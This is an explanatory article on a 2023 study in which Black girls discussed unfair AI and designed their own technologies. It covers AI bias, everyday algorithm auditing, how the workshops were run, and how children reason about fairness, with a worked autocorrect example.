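# Black girls analyzing and designing fair AI: the 2023 study by Solyst, Eslami and colleagues

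## The study, its authors and the ideas behind it

*I Would Like to Design*, by Solyst, Xie and colleagues, is a 14-page research paper about how Black girls judge artificial intelligence (AI) and what they would design themselves. Seven researchers published it in April 2023 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them better. The researchers ran workshops in which the girls discussed unfair AI, said who should be held responsible for it and came up with their own technologies. The paper belongs partly to research on the harm AI systems do, which had mostly involved adults, and partly to computing education for children, which had mostly focused on technical skills.

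Jaemarie Solyst is the first author, followed by Shixian Xie, Ellia Yang, Angela Stewart, Motahhare Eslami, Jessica Hammer and Amy Ogan. In human-computer interaction, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who guided it. Eslami is fifth of the seven, so it would be wrong to call the paper "Eslami's study", but Eslami's research on how ordinary people detect harmful AI is an important part of its background.

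The team came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Solyst was a doctoral student. In the University of Washington eScience Institute profile *Jaemarie Solyst*, Solyst describes a focus on young people from groups underrepresented in computing, who face greater risks from AI and whom the field overlooks as people who could help make it fair. The US National Science Foundation funded the work. The grant record, *Collaborative Research*, lists Ogan as a principal investigator and an award of $282,155 for a project on a social robot that learners can program. The project's stated aim was to improve computer science skills and attitudes, so the money came from education research rather than a program on AI ethics.

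### AI bias and the cases the team had in mind

AI bias is a pattern in an AI system's outputs that treats some groups of people worse than others or misrepresents them. *The Potential of Diverse Youth as Stakeholders* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an October follow-up by six of the same seven researchers, gives the example of a word processor that keeps autocorrecting a culturally Black American name. One wrong correction is only a nuisance, but it is bias if the program changes many such names and leaves other people's names alone. This can happen without anyone intending it. A likely cause is the training data, the examples from which a system learns. If few of the examples contain the name, the program treats it as a spelling mistake.

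Children may well use the word "bias" differently. In *Investigating Girls' Perspectives and Knowledge Gaps on Ethics and Fairness* (2023), Solyst, Axon and colleagues report on an earlier AI workshop they ran for 32 middle school girls. They used thematic analysis, labeling passages in the recordings, chat logs and girls' work and grouping the labels into themes. Asked what bias meant, the girls generally described a preference, in one girl's words "being in favor of one side or option over the other." This meaning doesn't fit the word processor, which has no preferences. Anyone running a workshop on AI bias probably has to address this difference early, or the discussion will drift toward bad intentions.

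The larger cases the team cites are now several years old, and they better reflect what researchers had in mind in 2023 than how current systems behave. In 2018 the press reported that Amazon had built a résumé-screening tool that gave women lower scores. In 2020 Twitter users drew attention to image-cropping software that cut people with darker skin out of photographs. Child welfare agencies use software to predict which children are at risk, and one such system falsely predicted maltreatment in Black families.

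These cases differ in who could have noticed the problem. A Twitter user could see a bad crop and post it for others to compare. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, and would need other applicants' scores to detect a pattern. A family flagged by the child welfare software may never learn that a prediction was involved, and the children in that family don't use the software. AI bias can harm young people who never use the system responsible, and in such cases asking users to report problems will not find much.

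### Everyday algorithm auditing

An algorithm audit tests an AI system from outside by giving it inputs and checking the outputs for problems. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), which Eslami co-wrote, quotes a definition that stresses querying the algorithm repeatedly, because one odd answer reveals little about how it works. Developers and researchers invented the practice, and their versions required considerable technical knowledge. In a scraping audit, for instance, the auditor sends a system many queries and observes how it behaves.

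Experts can only test for problems they think of, and some problems appear only once many people are using a system for ordinary purposes. Eslami and several collaborators coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for when ordinary users notice and report a system's harmful behavior while using it. The researchers reviewed cases from a range of platforms in which users came together without an organizer, formed guesses about a possible bias and tested them.

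*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022), with Eslami as last author, then examined how people look for harmful behavior in a search engine. Participants' personal experience of bias in society heavily guided what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. Groups also made sense of the results in ways that individuals could not easily have done alone. Both findings bear on who should take part in an audit. If people look for the kinds of unfairness they have met, auditors with similar lives will miss the same problems, however skilled they are.

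In their October 2023 paper, Solyst and colleagues take a four-step process from this work. The process could apply, for example, when a phone keeps changing a girl's name into another word.

1. Noticing a problem. The girl sees that the phone has changed her name again and suspects that this is more than a slip.
2. Raising awareness. She reports it to the company or posts about it, and a few other people answer that the same thing happens to them.
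3. Testing guesses with new inputs. The group types in a list of names, some common among Black Americans and some common among white Americans, and compares what the phone does with each.
4. Remedy. The company changes the software so that it accepts the names.

Users can carry out the first three steps without seeing any code, and Solyst and colleagues point out that the process requires reactions and feedback more than a strong technical understanding of AI. Only the people who control the system can take the fourth step, and they sometimes do so under pressure. When an algorithm used to grade British students in 2020 put working-class students at a disadvantage, young people protested, their parents added to the pressure, and the government withdrew the algorithm. The protests succeeded in large part because the harm was widespread and well publicized, and a girl with a misspelled name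 has much less leverage.

Until 2023, researchers had studied everyday auditing only with adults. Solyst and colleagues suspect this was due to assumptions that children cannot understand the technical or ethical side of AI, or that adults should shield them from serious subjects. This is plausible, but they offer it as a belief and did not survey researchers to check it. Another reason may be that the idea of everyday auditing was only a few years old and adults are easier to recruit. The team described auditing as an adults-only field six months after the CHI paper appeared, so they seem not to have counted the Black girls' workshops as audits. That is a reason not to cite the workshops as evidence that children can carry out all four steps.

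The gap has since begun to close. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, ran a workshop in which 17 teenagers looked for problems in AI systems themselves. Eslami was again the last author. Eslami has also continued to do research with adults. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, classified the ways people respond "from below" to harm from algorithms. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a tool that helps users of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, notice possible harms and describe them in a form that companies can act on.

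### Why the team worked with Black girls

The team worked with Black girls mainly because the girls are exposed to biased systems and few people like them build those systems.

As evidence of exposure, the October paper cites a survey in which 95 percent of teenagers said they had access to a smartphone, along with cases of harm to Black people and to women. Most of those cases concern either race or gender. The Amazon tool marked women down, and the child welfare predictions harmed Black families. Black girls belong to both groups, and Arizona State University's *Black girls as creators in the field of AI*, a page about a later research project, calls the combined effect of racism and sexism on them "double jeopardy." One work the team cites, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, examined the combination directly and found that commercial programs for analyzing faces made the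 most errors on darker-skinned women. The paper's argument combines what researchers know about Black people, women and teenagers. That is reasonable, but none of this evidence measures how often Black girls in particular encounter biased outputs.

The second reason is that design and education in technology often exclude girls, as Solyst and colleagues observe in the paper on their earlier workshop. They also note that the learners in previous studies of AI education had often been mostly boys. Researchers therefore knew little about how girls understand AI. The workshop helped correct this, but only two of its 32 participants gave their race as Black (three gave no answer). A study of girls in general can easily include almost no Black girls, which alone would justify a separate study.

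If personal experience shapes what auditors notice, as the earlier finding suggests, a company with few Black women on its staff is likely to miss some failures that a Black girl would spot quickly. One girl can't necessarily speak for all the others, though, and a small group might not catch most of the failures. The NSF has continued to fund this kind of work. Arizona State University lists an award of $3,206,383 from October 2023 to September 2028 for a project on Black girls as creators of AI. Stewart received nearly $1.3 million for the University of Pittsburgh's part in the same project, according to Pittwire, the university's news site. The project will run after-school and summer camps for girls aged 9 to 14.

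### Fairness, accountability and ways of teaching

"Fair" can mean at least two things in discussions of AI. Equality means giving everyone the same, and equity means giving each person what their situation requires. The two can conflict in voice recognition, which has had trouble with some accents, more feminine voices and children. Suppose a company can afford 10,000 new recordings to improve its voice assistant. Equality would require collecting the same number from every group of speakers. Equity would require collecting most of them from the people the assistant misunderstands, until it works about as well for them as for everyone else. A girl who says that fair AI "treats everyone the same" has not necessarily rejected equity, since she may never have met a case where the two conflict.

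Accountability concerns who must answer for harm an AI system does, and what they must do about it. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy organization, sets a demanding standard. It wants continuous oversight of AI systems by independent outsiders, and laws that require companies and government agencies to keep documentation, submit to audits and give civil society groups access. It also wants people to have a working way to contest a harmful decision and have it corrected. For example, if an AI tool wrongly denies someone a welfare payment, that person should be able to report the error easily and then receive the money with interest for the lost time. An apology or a software update that protects later applicants may not be enough, because the person would still be owed the money.

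The study also draws on an asset-based approach to teaching, which starts from what participants already know and can do rather than from what they lack. In the team's earlier workshop, the organizers assumed no knowledge of computing but relied on the girls' knowledge of their own communities. They asked the girls to choose a local problem, imagine an AI robot that could help with it, and work out whom the robot might benefit or harm.

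Culturally responsive computing is computing education built around learners' identities, cultures and power to change technology. It shares the asset-based starting point but also aims for learners to criticize existing technology and make something different. A teacher could base a lesson on what pupils already know without discussing who designed the software they use. In the FACET Lab's *A Culturally-Responsible Social Programmable Robot*, a related project in which Stewart and Ogan take part, learners program in a visual language and, in the same lessons, discuss power, identity and how both affect the design of technology. Supporters of the approach think children need programming skill, but that this skill alone does not give them a sense that they can shape technology.

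Such teaching aims at critical AI literacy, the ability to question what an AI system does, whom it serves and whom it harms, as well as to use it. Before the earlier workshop, for example, 10 of the 14 girls who answered the question said that AI was smarter than they were. In interviews afterward, 5 of 10 said that it was not, or that neither was smarter. Some of them reasoned that people build AI and that it does badly on things it has had little training in. The interviewees had volunteered and there was no comparison group, so these numbers are weak evidence that the workshop changed the girls' views. Technical knowledge changed less. Four of seven interviewees could give a technical definition of AI, and two of those four could already do so before the workshop.

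## How to run the workshop

According to Solyst and colleagues' October 2023 paper, the girls in the study were 9 to 12 years old, in fifth and sixth grade, and had little background in computing. The unfair AI they considered included autocorrect changing a Black American name, biased search results and biased job advertisements. The team's earlier workshop for middle school girls is easier to copy, because Solyst and colleagues list its activities in order and say where it fell short. In both workshops, girls discussed existing AI and invented new AI. The participants in the 2023 study were all Black and slightly younger (the earlier girls were 11 to 14). The researchers also asked them who should be responsible for harm; the earlier workshop had no separate activity on that question.

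### Recruitment and setting

The earlier workshop was part of five online computing camps for girls, held over five months. Of the 32 girls, 25 came from a robotics organization on the East Coast and seven from a general girls' organization in the Southwest. Groups ranged from 3 to 13 girls. Solyst and colleagues kept the workshop under three hours because long programs and commutes keep some children away, but recruiting through a robotics organization partly defeats the purpose of making it easier to attend. Twenty-one of the girls had some computing experience, so the workshop is weak evidence of how complete beginners would cope.

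Recruiting Black girls through a school or youth center they already attend makes more sense for this workshop. The team did this for the family workshops in the October 2023 paper, working with a school where 92 percent of pupils were Black. The school sent messages to parents, and a researcher staffed a table at a family night. Families who sign up this way are probably still more interested in computing than their neighbors, but they don't need to have joined a robotics club first.

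It helps to settle payment with the host early. The team paid $20 to each child and $50 to each parent in the family workshops. The organizers of an after-school program in the same study refused payment, partly because they thought it unfair to girls who attended but didn't take part in the research. In *Critical AI Literacy through Exploring Generative AI Limitations*, Solyst, Pan and colleagues describe a later summer camp where each of 11 Black girls received $100 regardless of how many sessions she attended, so a girl could stop coming without losing money. In the family workshops, parents and children signed separate consent forms, and the researchers asked again before recording or taking photographs, which gave a child who had agreed at home a chance to change her mind.

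### The activities in order

The main session of the earlier workshop took about 90 minutes. After the first group, the team split it into two parts, and some girls then attended only one.

1. Bias. The girls discussed what they thought the word meant.
2. Guessing game. They looked at pictures of technology, such as personalized recommendations and a hairdryer, and guessed which used AI.
3. Algorithms. The instructor explained that an algorithm has an input, steps that change the input, and an output. The last two groups practiced with a recipe, which turns ingredients into a favorite food.
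4. Training data. The instructor defined AI and explained how it learns from examples.
5. Drawing game. The girls played Google's Quick, Draw!, in which a program tries to recognize what the player is drawing. They then looked through other players' drawings to work out why it had failed on some of theirs.
6. Video. They watched four minutes on AI bias and discussed where else it could do harm.
7. Digital assistants. On a shared online whiteboard, they listed how assistants such as Alexa and Siri could help or harm people, and what training data would make them fairer.
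8. Community robot. They went through the same questions for the robots they had imagined for local problems.

The last two groups also had a 90-minute session two days later. Each girl designed a future AI technology of any form and filled in slides on the problem it addressed, whom it could help or harm, and what data it should learn from.

Eight activities in 90 minutes leaves about 11 minutes for each. Most groups had time to conclude that the drawing program fails on drawings unlike those in its data, but not to explore training data in depth, and Solyst and colleagues recommend giving it more time. The way the whiteboard work included everyone is worth keeping. Every girl contributed at least one sticky note, and a girl who preferred not to write could speak or type while the facilitator filled in the note.

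### What the design activities produced

The design activities revealed more about what the girls cared about than about how well they understood bias. Common subjects were the environment, animals and fitting in at school. One girl wanted to stop deer from eating the plants in her backyard. These are good problems, but designing a robot to deter deer gives a group little reason to discuss unfair training data.

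The girls named an average of five harms for existing digital assistants but only two for the robots they designed. Solyst and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to criticize their own ideas, or technology that doesn't exist yet. The robot activity came after the assistant activity, so tiredness could also explain part of the gap. A facilitator with several groups could check this by having half the groups do the robot activity first.

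The girls often treated fairness as kindness. When discussing harm, they tended to blame the technology itself, especially robots that turn "evil," and rarely the people who made it. The workshop may have encouraged this, since the camps taught robotics and the community activity called for a robot. Even in the final project, which allowed any form, 9 of 16 girls chose a robot. A robot is easier to blame than a search engine because it looks like something that could intend harm.

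The October 2023 study used a narrower task. The researchers handed out printed screenshots of search results and other AI outputs, with scissors, glue and markers, and asked each participant to add a way of raising a concern. This task ties each design to a fault in a real system. It also largely determines what kind of design participants produce, and reporting and feedback features were the most common. A facilitator who wants to know whether girls would ban a system, replace it or ignore it should ask a more open question.

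### Choosing examples

The workshop should start with familiar examples, because the girls in the 2023 study understood the autocorrected name more easily than search results or job advertisements. A fifth grader may have seen her own name autocorrected, but she has probably never applied for a job. To see bias in job advertisements, she has to imagine many adults receiving different ones. The workshop should still include the unfamiliar examples later, because girls who see only familiar ones could conclude that AI bias is just a visible annoyance.

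Any example the facilitator gives can also suggest an answer. In the earlier workshop, the facilitator mentioned that digital assistants have trouble with accents, and the girls then discussed language barriers. At the summer camp, a researcher showed the girls a long multiplication that ChatGPT got wrong, then asked them to make it fail. Five of the 11 tried math problems. They may have been copying the researcher, but math is also an obvious thing to try, and at least one girl already used ChatGPT for it. To judge such results, readers need a list of the examples the facilitator gave. Answers that differ from those examples, like the deer, are better evidence of the girls' own thinking.

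Another check is to mix four or five harmless examples in with the biased ones, so that a reader can see whether participants are telling the two apart or objecting to everything. In the October 2023 study, most groups saw biased images and one page of search results for "trees," which the researchers considered harmless. In two of the three groups that saw the page, participants found bias there too, for instance because all the trees were green and healthy and none came from a desert. Solyst and colleagues treat this as insight that the adults had missed. Another explanation is that the participants had worked out that their task was to find something unfair. One harmless example cannot settle which explanation is right.

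### When to define bias

Defining AI bias at the start gives the girls words for what they see, but they may just repeat the definition. In *RAD*, Solyst, Amspoker and colleagues (2025) first showed 21 middle school girls a story in which an image generator produced pictures of chief executives, and the girls wrote any unfairness they saw on sticky notes. When the ideas slowed down, the researchers defined bias and gave examples of stereotyping and of "erasure," where a group does not appear at all, and then the girls looked again.

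A racially mixed group of 17 wrote 80 notes before hearing a definition of bias and 20 after. A group of four Black girls wrote 15 before and 8 after. The girls had already talked about fairness, but most of what they noticed came before anyone defined bias, which is a good reason to ask what participants notice before defining it. The definition's effect is less clear, since a second look would probably have produced some new notes anyway. The content of the notes is better evidence that it helped than the count, because one table used the new idea to point out that the pictures "erase[d]" disabilities. A larger workshop could test the definition's effect by asking half the tables to look again without hearing it.

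### Who is in the room

Comparing the two groups in that workshop cannot show whether Black girls speak more freely among themselves, because the mixed group was also older on average and had already learned about data. The case for an all-Black group rests on other research. According to *Mirror Mentoring*, an article on 11 Black women who taught at a virtual computing camp, several studies have found that Black girls benefit from programs whose staff, mentors and peers resemble them. The article also cautions that researchers know too little about how such mentors affect the girls' later learning.

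Participants can also fail to mention an identity they all share. Only one girl in the earlier workshop named sexism as a problem she wanted AI to help solve, even though identity and power were central to the camps. Solyst and colleagues think the all-girls setting may have made sexism less noticeable. The same could happen with race in an all-Black group, so a facilitator shouldn't assume that girls who don't mention race are unconcerned about it.

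The adults' identity may matter too. None of the October 2023 paper's six authors identified as Black, and they acknowledge that working for a private university may have affected the balance of power. At the later summer camp, the team had a coordinator from the school's neighborhood who spoke up for the school's needs. This is a sensible step for outsiders, but a child may still tell a visiting researcher what she thinks the researcher wants to hear. None of these studies had different adults lead the same workshop, so they can't show how large the effect is.

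Participants influence each other too. In the October 2023 study, younger children mostly described fairness as equality, then tended to agree when someone older brought up equity. They may have learned something or just deferred. As precautions, the researchers had each participant write down a judgment of every example before the group discussed it, and had parents let children speak first. A view that appears on several sheets written beforehand probably belongs to several children, but one that appears only after a confident speaker has voiced it should count as little more than one opinion.

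Mixed-age groups are still better for teaching. The girls in the 2023 study sometimes struggled to consider what the makers of AI are responsible for. In October, children with little computing knowledge got further when they talked with parents and more experienced peers. A group of similar age and experience is better for finding out what the girls think on their own.

### Recording and analysis

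The team recorded the earlier workshop on Zoom and saved the chat logs and whiteboards. Together with interviews, these gave it about 14 hours of material. To protect the girls' privacy, the team didn't record continuously at the summer camp. Instead, at least four researchers took notes, and software recorded the laptop screens. As a result, the team couldn't always tell who had said something or why a girl had typed a particular prompt. Without names or participant codes, five similar remarks could come from five girls or from one. Note-takers can largely solve this by giving each girl a code and writing it beside every remark.

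Interviews only partly reveal participants' motives. The girls in the earlier workshop often said that AI could turn against humans, a common science fiction plot. Yet only 2 of the 9 interviewees who answered the question thought the media had influenced their ideas.

The team usually uses thematic analysis. For the earlier workshop, two researchers separately drew up themes from all the material, combined their lists, and discussed them with the others until everyone agreed. Working separately at first reduces the chance that one person's expectations decide the result. However, agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how often the two disagreed. Readers can check how many girls are behind each theme, whether the quotations come from different girls, and whether the paper reports cases that don't fit. A theme illustrated by only one vivid quotation may rest on one girl.

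The team adjusted the workshop between camps and gave the opening survey only to the last two groups, so the survey results describe at most 17 of the 32 girls. With only ten interviews, one different answer would change a result by ten percentage points.

The lack of a comparison group is harder to fix afterward. The girls' answers on whether AI was smarter than they were changed, but a different number of girls answered each time. The team could have dealt with that by reporting each girl's two answers side by side. That would still not show that the workshop caused the change, since the rest of the camp or the repeated question might have caused it. Girls on a waiting list for a later session could answer the same questions twice before it starts. If their answers shifted just as much, the workshop would explain little of the change.

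## What the girls judged unfair and what they designed

The girls in the 2023 study were best at discussing unfair AI they had encountered themselves, such as autocorrect changing a name, and sometimes struggled with search results and job advertisements. Solyst and colleagues report this in their October 2023 paper, which also groups the girls with the children in the team's earlier workshop and in a 2020 study of children of color by Zoe Skinner, Stacey Brown and Greg Walsh.

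### What they called fair

Across the three studies, children described fair AI as equal, equitable, kind and free of technical faults. This summary combines all three groups, so it doesn't show how many of the Black girls held each idea, or whether they thought of equity without an adult's help. Equality was probably the most common idea. It usually came up first in the team's later workshops with 30 young people, and Solyst and colleagues say many of the ideas from those workshops match those in the 2023 and 2020 studies.

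Age alone could explain why a ten-year-old defines fairness as equality. In *Scaffolding Children's Sensemaking around Algorithmic Fairness*, Salac and colleagues (2023) cite research in which children dislike inequality from an early age and favor equity more as they get older. It would therefore be a mistake to treat her answer as a finding about Black girls or about AI.

Adults also disagree about what equity means. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) reviewed 202 papers and found that only 54 clearly defined the word. Some papers used it to mean giving people what they need, others to mean rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute, and others to mean equality. Kim and colleagues, who include Eslami, cite the Black girls' study as an example of the first meaning. But that is the researchers' definition,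 and a girl who argued that people who do more should get more would also be defending what some scholars call equity.

In the 2020 study, as Salac and colleagues summarize it, children considered AI agents fair if the agents communicated kindly. Kindness is a weaker test of an AI system, because a voice assistant can be polite and still fail to understand a girl's accent.

### The autocorrected name

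Suppose a girl called Jada types her name and the program changes it to "Jade." A simple spelling corrector compares the possibility that she meant "Jada" and typed it correctly with the possibility that she meant "Jade" and got the last letter wrong. For each word, it multiplies the word's frequency in the training text by the probability that someone who meant that word would type "Jada."

Say that "Jade" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "Jada" 5 times. People who mean "Jada" type it correctly 95 percent of the time, and people who mean "Jade" type "Jada" by mistake 1 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works like this:

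- "Jade" scores 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.
- "Jada" scores 5 × 0.95 = 4.75.

"Jade" has the higher score, so the program changes the name. If "Jada" had occurred 11 times, it would have scored 10.45 and the program would have kept it.

Nobody in this example dislikes the name Jada, and the program applies the same rule to everyone. Emily keeps her name because it is common in the training text, but Jada loses hers. A girl who defines fairness as treating everyone the same would have to look at the results for the two names, and not only at the rule, to call this unfair. Salac and colleagues cite research suggesting that younger children care more about a fair process and older ones more about a fair outcome, so some fifth graders might accept the rule once they see it.

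The four ideas of fairness lead to different complaints and different repairs. The repairs in this table are illustrations, not the girls' own designs.

| Idea of fairness | What is wrong | Possible repair | What the repair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Getting someone's name wrong is rude. | The program asks politely before changing a name. | Jada has to answer the question every day and Emily never does. |
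| No technical faults | The program made a mistake. | The company adds "Jada" to the dictionary. | Other uncommon names still change. |
| Equality | Emily's name stays as she typed it. | The program stops correcting names altogether. | Everyone loses help with real typing errors. |
| Equity | The program has seen too few names like hers. | The company collects more of the names it gets wrong, until errors are about equally rare for all groups. | Someone has to decide which groups to compare. |

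The second of the four is the easiest to mistake for a full solution. If a girl suggests adding her name to the dictionary, a facilitator can ask what happens to the next girl whose name is missing.

### Why search results and job advertisements are harder

Jada knows what she typed, sees the change and can watch it happen again, but she sees no sign of a job advertisement that she is never shown. Suppose a website shows an advertisement for engineers to 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. A woman who doesn't see it learns almost nothing about whether her gender was the reason, because 40 percent of men don't see it either.

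Asking a few friends would hardly help, because the evidence has to be collected from many people. In groups of ten men and ten women, the website's percentages would typically produce a gap of about two people. But if the website tossed a coin for each person, the two groups would still differ by two or more about half the time. With 100 men and 100 women, the expected gap is 20, and coin tosses would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

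Search results are less hidden, since the pictures are on the page, but a girl still has to know what to compare them with. A page of nurses who are nearly all women could look like an accurate picture of nursing. To call it biased, she needs some idea of how many nurses are men, or a view on whether search results should copy the world.

Solyst and colleagues attribute the girls' difficulty to bias that is both unintentional and "scalable," meaning that it can spread to many people. This can't be the whole explanation, because nobody intends autocorrect to change the name either, and the same program runs on many computers. The more important difference is probably that the girls could have experienced the autocorrect problem directly.

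Research on moral development supports this reading. Salac and colleagues summarize the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children up to about 11 judge actions more by their outcomes than by the intentions behind them. If that is right, a ten-year-old should be able to call a job advertisement unfair even when nobody meant harm, but she might well not do so if she can't see the outcome.

Children may need help even with visible harms, however. Solyst and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Merijke Coenraad in which Black children aged 8 to 12 needed support in considering both visible harms, such as scams, and invisible ones, such as tracking. Salac and colleagues instead stress Coenraad's finding that young people were aware of visible harms without any instruction. Both findings can be true if children notice visible harms by themselves but need help thinking them through.

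The October paper adds that children coped better with harm that was intentional and had a physical form, such as a robot programmed to do evil. The robot example comes from the team's earlier workshop, so comparing it with the job advertisements means comparing different groups of children. This makes it weaker evidence than the comparison between the name and the less familiar cases.

### Who should answer for the harm

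The person who programmed an evil robot is clearly to blame, but in Jada's case several people could be. Engineers wrote the rule, someone chose the training text, and a company released the program without checking how it handled names like hers. Each of them did something ordinary. This may be why the girls sometimes struggled to consider what the makers of AI are responsible for. A girl who blames "the computer" may be unaware of these people and their decisions rather than excusing the company.

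Blaming the company also doesn't settle what it must do next. In Jada's case, the company might have to repair the program for everyone with an affected name, check that the repair worked, and give users a way to report names the repair missed. A facilitator will learn more about this by asking "What should they have to do now?" than by asking only "Whose fault is it?", and the first question also leads into a design activity.

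### What they designed

The title of the 2023 paper begins with "I would like to design," in a girl's voice. This presents her as a designer, whereas much of computing education would present her as a future programmer. The rest of the title pairs "analyzing" with "ideating," or coming up with ideas, so the girls were to propose technology as well as criticize it. Solyst and colleagues give a reason for this approach in October, when they explain that they used a craft activity because designing shows how young people imagine themselves taking part, as well as whether they can spot a problem. The title's opening words are good evidence that one girl was interested in designing AI, but they don't show that the others were, or how well any of their ideas would work.

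In October, the team describes the designs only in general terms. It says that, like the children in the other two studies, the girls could imagine AI helping with social problems they cared about, without necessarily knowing exactly how it works. Such a design might not address bias. An AI tutor for children who can't afford lessons would make access to help more equitable, but it could still misunderstand some of those children's accents. A facilitator has to ask separately whether the purpose is fair and whether the system would treat its users fairly.

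Two designs from the team's later workshops show how much the idea of fairness behind a design matters. A nine-year-old girl of mixed race added an X to the pictures on a page of search results for "food" so she could remove the ones that made her want fast food. A 12-year-old Black participant wanted AI-generated pictures of a rich doctor, which had shown only white men, to include disabled people, women and people of color.

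The X gives one user control over what she sees. The equivalent for Jada would be a personal dictionary, which would fix the problem on her own computer but not for other people named Jada. The second design is closer to equality because it would change the pictures for everyone. But someone would have to decide who should appear and how often, which can be left open in a drawing.

### How other children reasoned about hidden bias

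Salac and colleagues tried a more structured way of discussing bias that children can't easily see. Between July and November 2022, they held three online discussions, each lasting up to 45 minutes, with 16 children aged 8 to 12 in three US states. No more than two children took part at a time, and siblings took part together, so that they could debate and support each other. Each discussion started from a short story:

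- Ahmad wants to study nursing, but when he searches for pictures of nurses, almost all of them are women.
- A smart speaker responds to all of Alex's friends except Maximo, who has just moved to the US from Mexico.
- Each classroom in a school with white pupils has six boxes of supplies, and each classroom in a school with Black pupils has one.

The researchers then revealed more about the cause in stages. Depending on the story, they explained whether a computer had been involved, what rules it followed, what data it used and who had built it. They called the algorithm "rules" and the absence of bias "fairness" because the children might not know the technical terms. The children responded aloud at each stage, then brainstormed ideas on a shared online board. If a child mentioned another group, the researchers asked how the rules would affect that group.

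The children reasoned about both explicit and implicit effects of bias, often drawing on their own lives. Their task differed from the Black girls' work with search results and job advertisements, which may explain why they appeared to do better. The child hears in each story who is losing out, and the adult then supplies the hidden causes one at a time, so the child doesn't have to discover that a pattern exists. The study suggests that children of this age can reason about hidden bias once they have the facts, but they might still struggle to imagine those facts unaided.

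The children also differed in race. None of the 16 was Black, according to their parents' descriptions. They considered the two schools largely as outsiders, while a Black girl discussing an autocorrected name may be talking about herself. It would be wrong to rank one group's understanding above the other's based on these two studies.

Salac and colleagues also found that the children distrusted technology and preferred people to resolve unfairness, whereas earlier research had often found that children trust AI too much. The stories may explain some of the difference, since technology plays a part in an unfair result in all three. A fourth story, in which a person treats someone unfairly and a computer detects it, would test whether the children's distrust extended beyond these examples.

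The staged approach would suit the name example. A facilitator could first show the girls the change from "Jada" to "Jade," then the rule, then the word counts, and finally explain that nobody had tested such names. Asking the girls after each stage who should fix the error would show whether their answers change as they learn more.

### Whether the girls understood what they said

A girl who says it is unfair for the program to change Jada's name may mean that the change is rude, or that the program does this to many names like Jada's for reasons unrelated to rudeness. Only the second meaning shows an understanding of AI bias. The example makes it hard to tell which she means, because almost anyone would object to having her own name changed.

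Solyst and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the October paper, where they say that group discussion can leave it unclear who knows what and who holds which opinion. Their individual answer sheets and short interviews help separate one child's view from another's.

These methods help less when a child gives a sincere answer for a poor reason, unless someone asks why. In those later workshops, two children aged 9 and 10 suggested that a page of wedding pictures was fair because it showed happy people. A tally of "fair" and "unfair" answers would have counted them the same as anyone who had looked carefully at who was in the pictures and found enough variety.

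The team's broader answer is that auditing doesn't require a strong technical understanding, which is true of reporting a problem. A company can investigate Jada's complaint even if she thinks the program is being mean to her. But the team also writes in the October paper that the children could "understand unfairness" in AI examples from their own experience, and a complaint alone isn't enough to support this claim.

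A few follow-up questions would test it:

1. Which other names would the program probably change?
2. Would this still happen if everyone at the company liked the name?
3. If Jada adds her name to her own computer's dictionary, who still has the problem?
4. A voice assistant keeps misunderstanding Jada's grandmother. Could the cause be similar?

The first three questions are about the pattern, the lack of intention and the number of people affected. The fourth tests whether the girl can apply the idea to another system, though the case is fairly easy because the grandmother would notice the problem herself. A job advertisement that never arrives is a harder test. The girls had difficulty with such cases, which is a reason to say they recognized familiar unfairness rather than that they understood AI bias in general.

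## Whether young people can serve as critics of AI

The 2023 paper's case for treating girls as designers rests partly on what young people want. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the paper as finding that they want to help design technology and define how it should work. *Emergent Technology, Emergent Critique* (Ojeda-Ramirez, Durall Gazulla and Peppler, 2026) cites another argument, that people affected by a new technology have a democratic claim to help shape it.

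Both are reasons to listen to girls, but neither shows that they would judge AI well. The 2023 study gives some cause for doubt. In a later paper, Solyst and colleagues cite it when they say that young people may trust AI over humans to make unbiased high-stakes decisions. A girl who trusts AI in this way may want a say in it but not look for its mistakes.

In October 2023, Solyst and colleagues examined three assumptions about young people: that they can't understand the technology, that they can't understand the ethics, and that they need protection from serious subjects.

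### How much they need to know

To test these assumptions, the team ran four workshops with 30 young people, from first to twelfth grade, and six parents. Eight high school girls attended a 45-minute workshop, and 12 middle schoolers attended a 90-minute one. The other ten children came with their parents to one of two family workshops, which lasted two hours. Participants saw up to eight examples of AI and wrote down whether each was fair or unfair, and why. In one example, face recognition software failed to detect a Black woman until she put on a white mask. In another, a search bar completed "why are asian" with a phrase about being good at math.

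Unfairness was harder to spot in a page of image results for "wedding" because it included some people of color. One 11-year-old pointed out that everyone was young, that white people were marrying only white people and Black people only Black people, and that there were no gay or lesbian couples. Another noticed that every couple wore a traditional white dress and black suit. The girls named specific groups and customs that were missing, which is much better evidence of understanding than just calling the results "unfair".

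Most of the participants' judgments matched those in earlier research, and everyone aged 11 or older could identify bias. However, only one example in the set was harmless, so anyone who always wrote "unfair" would also have done well.

The evidence is thinner for younger children. Only six participants were under 11, and the researchers analyzed the judgments of just four of them. They left out a seven-year-old because they couldn't tell which answers belonged to which example, and a nine-year-old who seemed confused by the task. The girls in the earlier 2023 study were 9 to 12, so someone planning a workshop for that age group shouldn't rely on the result for older participants.

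Participants with more technical knowledge gave more critical answers on subtle examples, such as image results for "food." Those with less tended to blame bias entirely on developers, although what users type can also affect a system. One 11-year-old was "pretty sure" that Google based its suggestions on actual searches. Young people can notice unfairness without knowing how AI works, but they will probably miss some problems and some causes.

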